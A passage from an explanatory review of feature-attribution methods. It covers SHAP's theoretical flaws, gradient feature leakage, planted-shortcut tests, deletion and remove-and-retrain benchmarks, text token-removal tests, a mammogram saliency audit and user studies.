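Each row has the same weight in the Shapley formula, so the score of x₄ is the average change, 11/64 or about 0.17. The scores have to add up to 0 − 0.1875, which leaves −23/192, or about −0.12, for each of the other features. x₄ has the largest score in absolute value, so a person who used this ranking to decide what to change would start with x₄, even though it is the only feature that cannot change the prediction.

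A relevant feature can score zero. The function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃) returns 1 at (1, 1, 1), and the values of x₁ and x₂ are enough to guarantee this. But knowing x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if only x₂ is known and lowers it by 0.25 if only x₃ is known. These effects cancel, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) adds constructions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. These proofs show that the problem can occur, but not how often it affects models trained on real data. Relevance is also an imperfect standard, because a single input that would never occur in practice is enough to make a set of features insufficient.

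All of these examples use exact Shapley values. In a separate experiment with decision trees for six datasets, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the feature rankings given by exact Shapley values with those from the SHAP software. The software ranked the features without error in only 113 of 3,200 cases. Better software could fix these approximation errors, but it would not change the examples above.

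### Changing the value function

Some replies keep the Shapley formula but no longer define v(S) as the expected output. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to that definition and proposes a replacement modelled on voting power. Its v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, just as a coalition either has enough votes to pass a law or does not. At (1, 1, 1, 1) in the example above, only sets that contain x₁, x₂ and x₃ are sufficient, so each of these features gets 1/3 and x₄ gets 0.

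*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a corrected score to be 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. It also aims for a method that works for non-numeric classes, which have no average. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that two classifiers with the same predictions always get the same corrected scores. Path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks this property, but the interventional version already has it.

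The corrected scores in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) can be relied on for deciding which features are relevant, but not for predicting the effect of a change. The paper says more broadly that users can safely rely on them for feature attribution. At (1, 1), both the AND and the OR of two features return 1. The corrected scores are ½ and ½ for both functions, although AND needs both features to guarantee that output and OR needs only one. Changing x₁ to 0 changes the output of AND to 0 but leaves the output of OR at 1. The corrected scores are not linear in the model, so they do not meet the premises of the impossibility theorem, but they still do not show this difference.

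The correction can also make the calculation harder. A fast algorithm can compute ordinary Shapley values for a family of Boolean circuits that includes binary decision trees. But according to Huang and Marques-Silva, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for this family as a whole, so a fast algorithm for scores that always reflect relevance is unlikely. Relevance is easy to decide for decision trees alone.

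### Restricting the models

Another reply is to use attributions only where the model's form makes them informative. In a linear model with independent features, Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = βᵢ·(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]),

where βᵢ is its coefficient. An applicant whose income is $10,000 above average and contributes 20 points can divide one number by the other. The result, 2 points per $1,000, correctly predicts the effect of any change in income. The impossibility theorem does not apply, because a linear model cannot change far from the input without also changing near it.

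A limit on curvature gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the input of a one-feature model is 1 unit from the baseline, and the slope changes by at most M per unit. The slope at the input then differs from the score by at most M/2. With a score of 1 and an M of 0.5, the slope is between 0.75 and 1.25, so a small increase in the feature must raise the output. No such limit holds for B, because its slope jumps from 3 to −1 at a single point, although a limit on the slope alone would not exclude it. Practical networks also contain many ReLU units with similar kinks, so an analyst would have to establish a limit on curvature before relying on it.

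### An answer to a different question

Defenders of attributions can also reply that the scores were never meant to predict changes. Kumar and colleagues describe a reading in which Shapley values explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. Under this reading, the score of 0.17 for x₄ is correct, because learning that x₄ is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely for someone who does not yet know all the other features. The positive sign means that x₄ counted against the actual prediction of 0.

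This reply defends the scores but gives up one of their main uses. It also depends on users knowing what the scores measure. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

The average can also be a strange point of comparison. The four-feature classifier returns only 0 or 1, so no input has the average output of 0.1875. People who ask for an explanation usually have a more specific alternative in mind. Kumar and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. If a long-winged beetle with one mutation is compared with a beetle that had neither that mutation nor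 that temperature, the temperature and the mutation each get a Shapley value of ½. Lipton argues that people prefer the temperature as an explanation, because it was necessary for the long wings, whereas the other mutation could have replaced the one the beetle had.

Choosing a particular reference case r, such as an applicant who got the loan, narrows the question to why the model outputs f(x) rather than f(r). But each Shapley value still averages over several changes, and only one of them starts from the actual input x. For the product x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with reference (0, 0), setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 6 when x₂ is 3 and by 0 when x₂ is 0. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these effects, 3, so it does not predict the effect of the change in either case.

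## Tests against planted shortcuts and removed inputs

A randomisation test can show that a map depends on the learned weights, but it cannot distinguish a correct map from its exact reverse. Checking which is correct requires independent knowledge of what the network uses. Researchers can plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the network relies on it and check whether the map highlights it. They can also remove the features that the map ranks highest and measure how far the network's output or accuracy falls.

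### Gradients that mark an empty block

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Trained networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and blanking out the lines changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit.

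The input gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues attribute this to *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the lines.

Even a linear model can reproduce the leakage. Suppose an input has ten features, where one of the first five is 1 or −1 and all the others are 0. The class is the sign of the non-zero feature, so the sum of the first five features classifies every input correctly. The gradient of this sum is 1 for each of the first five features, whichever of them is non-zero, and 0 for the rest. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width can have the same defect even though it could represent a better solution. Networks with 10,000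 hidden units showed the defect in practice.

These gradients correctly measure sensitivity, since a small signal at an empty position would change the output, but they don't show where the evidence in this image was. The gradients of adversarially trained networks showed this, because they highlighted only the digit. In the tests by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training made maps clearer but not consistently more faithful. The block images are better evidence in its favour, because the digit's position is known.

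### Confirming a suspected shortcut

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has no real connection with the task. One network for detecting hip fractures, for example, relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one dataset, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

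They then added the shortcut to images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the shortcut's class. The predictions of normal networks switched less than 10% of the time.

The table shows how similar the resulting maps were, measured by SSIM. The ideal map marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

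| Images and method | Tagged image: shortcut network against ideal map | Tagged image: normal network against ideal map | Untagged image: shortcut network against normal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knees, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
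| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The maps usually marked the tag when a network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network did not. For dogs, the normal network's gradient map was even closer to the ideal map than that of the network that used the tag. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it, unless the analyst also knows how bright the tag would be for a network without the shortcut. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to someone looking for it.

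Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible shortcut to compute the map for an image that contains the shortcut and for the class that the shortcut predicts. A more direct test is to add the tag to an image and run the network again, as they did to sort the networks, but this also requires suspecting the shortcut beforehand.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A user who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it, so the maps they see cannot mark the tag. The last column of the table covers this case. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if both networks produce similar maps, nothing will alert the user. They conclude that the methods cannot reliably detect an unknown shortcut.

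The numbers support this conclusion less directly than the paper suggests. By the paper's own scale, the gradient maps of the two networks were only weakly similar, so the shortcut may have changed them. But a user normally has only one network to examine, and a difference between two maps would not reveal what caused it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

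A shortcut can also be spread over the whole image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise AI-generated photographs in product reviews. Its area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.9999. But the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

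They found this shortcut by changing the files, without using a map. Compression leaves traces across the entire picture, so a map has no particular region to mark. Their first repair converted only the generated training images. The retrained detector then failed on generated images in their original format, giving them a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated. Converting both classes in the same way largely solved the problem.

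### Deletion curves and unfamiliar images

A *deletion curve* shows how the output changes as an analyst removes features in order of their scores. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) remove the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and record the output at each step. Suppose the class probability starts at 0.9. If the first three steps lower it to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 with one saliency map, and to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with another, the first map gets the better rating because the area under its curve is smaller.

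The curve has to show the output the user asked about. To explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", Elisha and colleagues plot the difference between the two probabilities, because removing fur might lower both equally.

Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, such as black, an average colour or a blur. As with masked words, the output may then fall only because the input is unfamiliar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

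The choice of replacement can change how methods rank. When Kuturin and colleagues switched from blurred values to the average colour, a group of region-based methods went from better than random to worse, or the reverse, for one of their detectors. But Elisha and colleagues tried several replacements and saw the same trends with all of them.

The results also depended on the detector. Kuturin and colleagues tested maps on locally edited photographs by deleting the regions the maps highlighted. With a detector that called 96 of 100 such photographs real, no map did better than a random one, probably because the detector's score was already low and had little room to fall. With a better detector, 12 of 17 methods beat random maps on edited photographs, and 8 did so on fully generated ones.

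### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove and retrain* (ROAR) to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar pictures. They replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A better ranking of the pixels should make accuracy fall faster as they remove more of them. They tested 18 methods on three large photograph collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each combination of method, collection and percentage.

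Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. They also did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than random, although it takes 15 times as much computation as a single map. Two of its variants, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

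The signs of the scores explain a small part of this difference. Squaring changes a ranking only if some scores are negative, and squaring a single gradient map raised it to slightly above random. Without squaring, the pixels that most strongly lower the class score rank as the least important.

Shah and colleagues retrained networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients and, separately, on only those with the smallest. For a simple network that reads house numbers, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, as they should be. For larger networks and two collections of photographs, they were less useful whenever the researchers kept under 40% of the image. Gradients from adversarially trained networks ranked the pixels much better.

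### What retraining measures

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar pictures by replacing the network that the map was supposed to explain. It therefore has the same weakness with copied features as leave-one-covariate-out importance. If a model uses only one of two identical features, a map that credits only that feature is correct, but a model retrained without it can use the copy, so ROAR rates the map poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can keep accuracy from falling until all of them are removed. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the original network very likely used the removed pixels.

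An artificial example by Hooker and colleagues shows that a model can depend on features that contain no signal about the class. The data have 16 features, and only four contain such a signal. All 16 also contain different multiples of the same random noise. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 features without a signal first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while the accuracy of retrained models stayed the same until only the four informative features were left. They consider the original model's drop in accuracy misleading because the 12 features contain no information about the class.

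The original model does use those 12 features, however. The best linear model subtracts the shared noise from the four informative features, and it estimates that noise partly from the other 12. Replacing the 12 with their average breaks the subtraction. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. The test without retraining therefore correctly identifies the features the original model uses, and ROAR those that carry a signal. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as indicating the key features of a dataset rather than those of one particular model.

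ROAR can give a map a better score for losing information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with two independent binary features, where the class equals x₁. Depending on the model, the map ranks either x₁ or x₂ first, each half of the time. When the test sets the top-ranked feature to 0, a retrained classifier can still reach 75% accuracy. If a processing step replaces every map with one that always ranks x₁ first, the accuracy falls to 50%. ROAR counts this as a better score, although the constant map contains no information about the model.

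In photographs, the shape of the removed area has a similar effect. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can often make up for scattered gaps but not for one large hole. Song and colleagues removed pixels from bird photographs at random, without using a model to choose them, and then retrained networks. The networks were still 71% accurate when half of the pixels were removed individually, but only 28% accurate when a rectangle of the same total size was removed.

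This gives blurry maps an advantage. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it lowered the average accuracy after retraining in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a related test that fills the gaps with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, also favoured blurred maps in 78 of 81. Many of the individual differences were small, and the effect was strongest for the bird photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing one method's maps made its ROAR results as good as those of the best methods. Gradient maps may therefore do poorly on ROAR partly because their scores are scattered.

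### Removing words from text

Text raises the same question of what to put in place of the missing features. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts. They measure how much of the original prediction survives as

(score with the kept tokens − score for an empty text) / (score for the full text − score for an empty text).

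In one example, a model gives the words "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". When the other words are deleted, the score is 0.72, so the two selected words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of that difference. When the other words are replaced instead, the score is 0.61 and the two words preserve 39%. Neither version is natural English, and the replacement produces "gorgeous a seductive an".

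Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size and report its *win rate*, the share of those selections it beats. An explanation no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%. In the example, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement.

The test covered seven language models and four English tasks. For one Llama model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights had a win rate of 86% with deletion, slightly ahead of gradients at 84%. With replacement, gradients stayed at 83% but attention fell to 43%, so a developer's choice between the two methods would depend on which version of the test they used. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching from deletion to replacement moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence.

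With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%. Most of these involved gradients, which often selected function words such as "a". Because the 18 include win rates as close to chance as 49.4%, fewer were clearly worse than random. A raw score without a random comparison would hide this problem. In a separate test on generated reasoning with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the steps that an explanation selected gave a raw score of 0.95, but removing random steps did better 81% of the time.

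Huang and Chan found that such comparisons can also favor a method just because its scores are higher. The older measures they examined keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so methods with higher scores keep more text. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores were rated better at preserving the prediction, 0.132 against 0.089.

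Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps an equal expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the words on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keeps about 36% without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

After this correction, random scores were the worst at preserving the prediction, on average over five datasets. But when measured by how much the output changes after removing important words, random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one language model and two on the other. Controlling the amount of text removes one unfair advantage, but the model still receives unfamiliar inputs because the test replaces the embeddings of missing tokens with zeros.

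### Tumours in dense breast tissue

When experts have marked the relevant part of an image, researchers can check whether a saliency map highlights it. Jaheen (2026) did this for 1,345 mammogram views with cancer in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide tumours. Jaheen tested whether saliency maps are also worse at locating cancers in dense breasts.

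A large tumour is easier to hit by accident than a small one, so the scores must allow for chance. One score compares the saliency per pixel inside the tumour with that in the rest of the breast, in *bits*, each a factor of two. For example, a tumour that covers 1.3% of the breast and receives 2.6% of the saliency scores about 1 bit, and a map uniform across the breast scores 0. A simpler score counts a hit if the map's highest point lies within 5 mm of the tumour. The table shows the difference between dense and other breasts, averaged over three networks. Negative values mean worse maps for dense breasts.

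| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Saliency ratio, unadjusted | Saliency ratio, adjusted for the kinds of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −0.86 bits | −0.15 bits |
| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −0.62 bits | +0.10 bits |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −1.27 bits | −0.56 bits |

Much of the gap arises because the two groups have different kinds of cancer. Calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) were more common in dense breasts (59% against 32%), and the maps scored 1.8 bits lower on them than on solid lumps. The difference in lesion types alone therefore produces a gap of about 0.27 × 1.8, or 0.5 bits. After adjustment, only the gap for occlusion was statistically significant. It came mainly from one network and was no longer significant when the adjustment could differ between methods.

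The adjusted figures may leave out part of density's real effect, because density may affect which cancers doctors detect, and so which types end up in the data. Whatever the cause, patients with dense breasts receive worse maps.

Jaheen also tested whether the networks used the tumours. Filling in a tumour with the surrounding tissue lowered a network's cancer score less in dense breasts than in others. A map that misses a tumour in a dense breast may therefore accurately describe a network that hardly used the tumour. The audit covers digitised film images in which a radiologist had already found a lesion, so it does not show how the maps would perform in screening.

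### Human expectations and human performance

A map can mark the region people expect without marking what the model relies on, and the reverse. In the tests by Kuturin and colleagues, occlusion was among the best methods at finding regions whose deletion changed the detector's score. But its overlap with the region that the editing tool was asked to change was 0.26, compared with 0.46 for a blob placed in the centre of every photograph. The blob did well because the edits were often near the centre. Deleting the area it marked changed the score no more than deleting random areas did.

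Basu and Chakraborty detected no relationship between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as reasons. The correlations were below 0.04 for three language models, each with about 400 texts. A weak relationship could go undetected in samples of this size, but a strong one would have shown up. Agreement with human annotations is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the model.

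To test whether maps help people find faults, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model themselves, and only some were told about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, shortcut network | Told, normal network | Told, shortcut network |
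|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, the SmoothGrad map lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to 3. That is some evidence that the map is useful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues do not count it as a rejection. A warning did not make the map more effective. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty network. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept named beforehand, such as "tag", so they too can only test for a shortcut that somebody has thought of.

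The ratings in this study are more informative than those that students gave to smoother maps in the experiment by Bhusal and colleagues, because here the researchers knew which network was faulty. But a map that helps people decide whether to recommend a network might not help them predict its output for a new image, or vice versa. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which showing people attribution maps was no more effective in image tasks than showing them the most similar training images.
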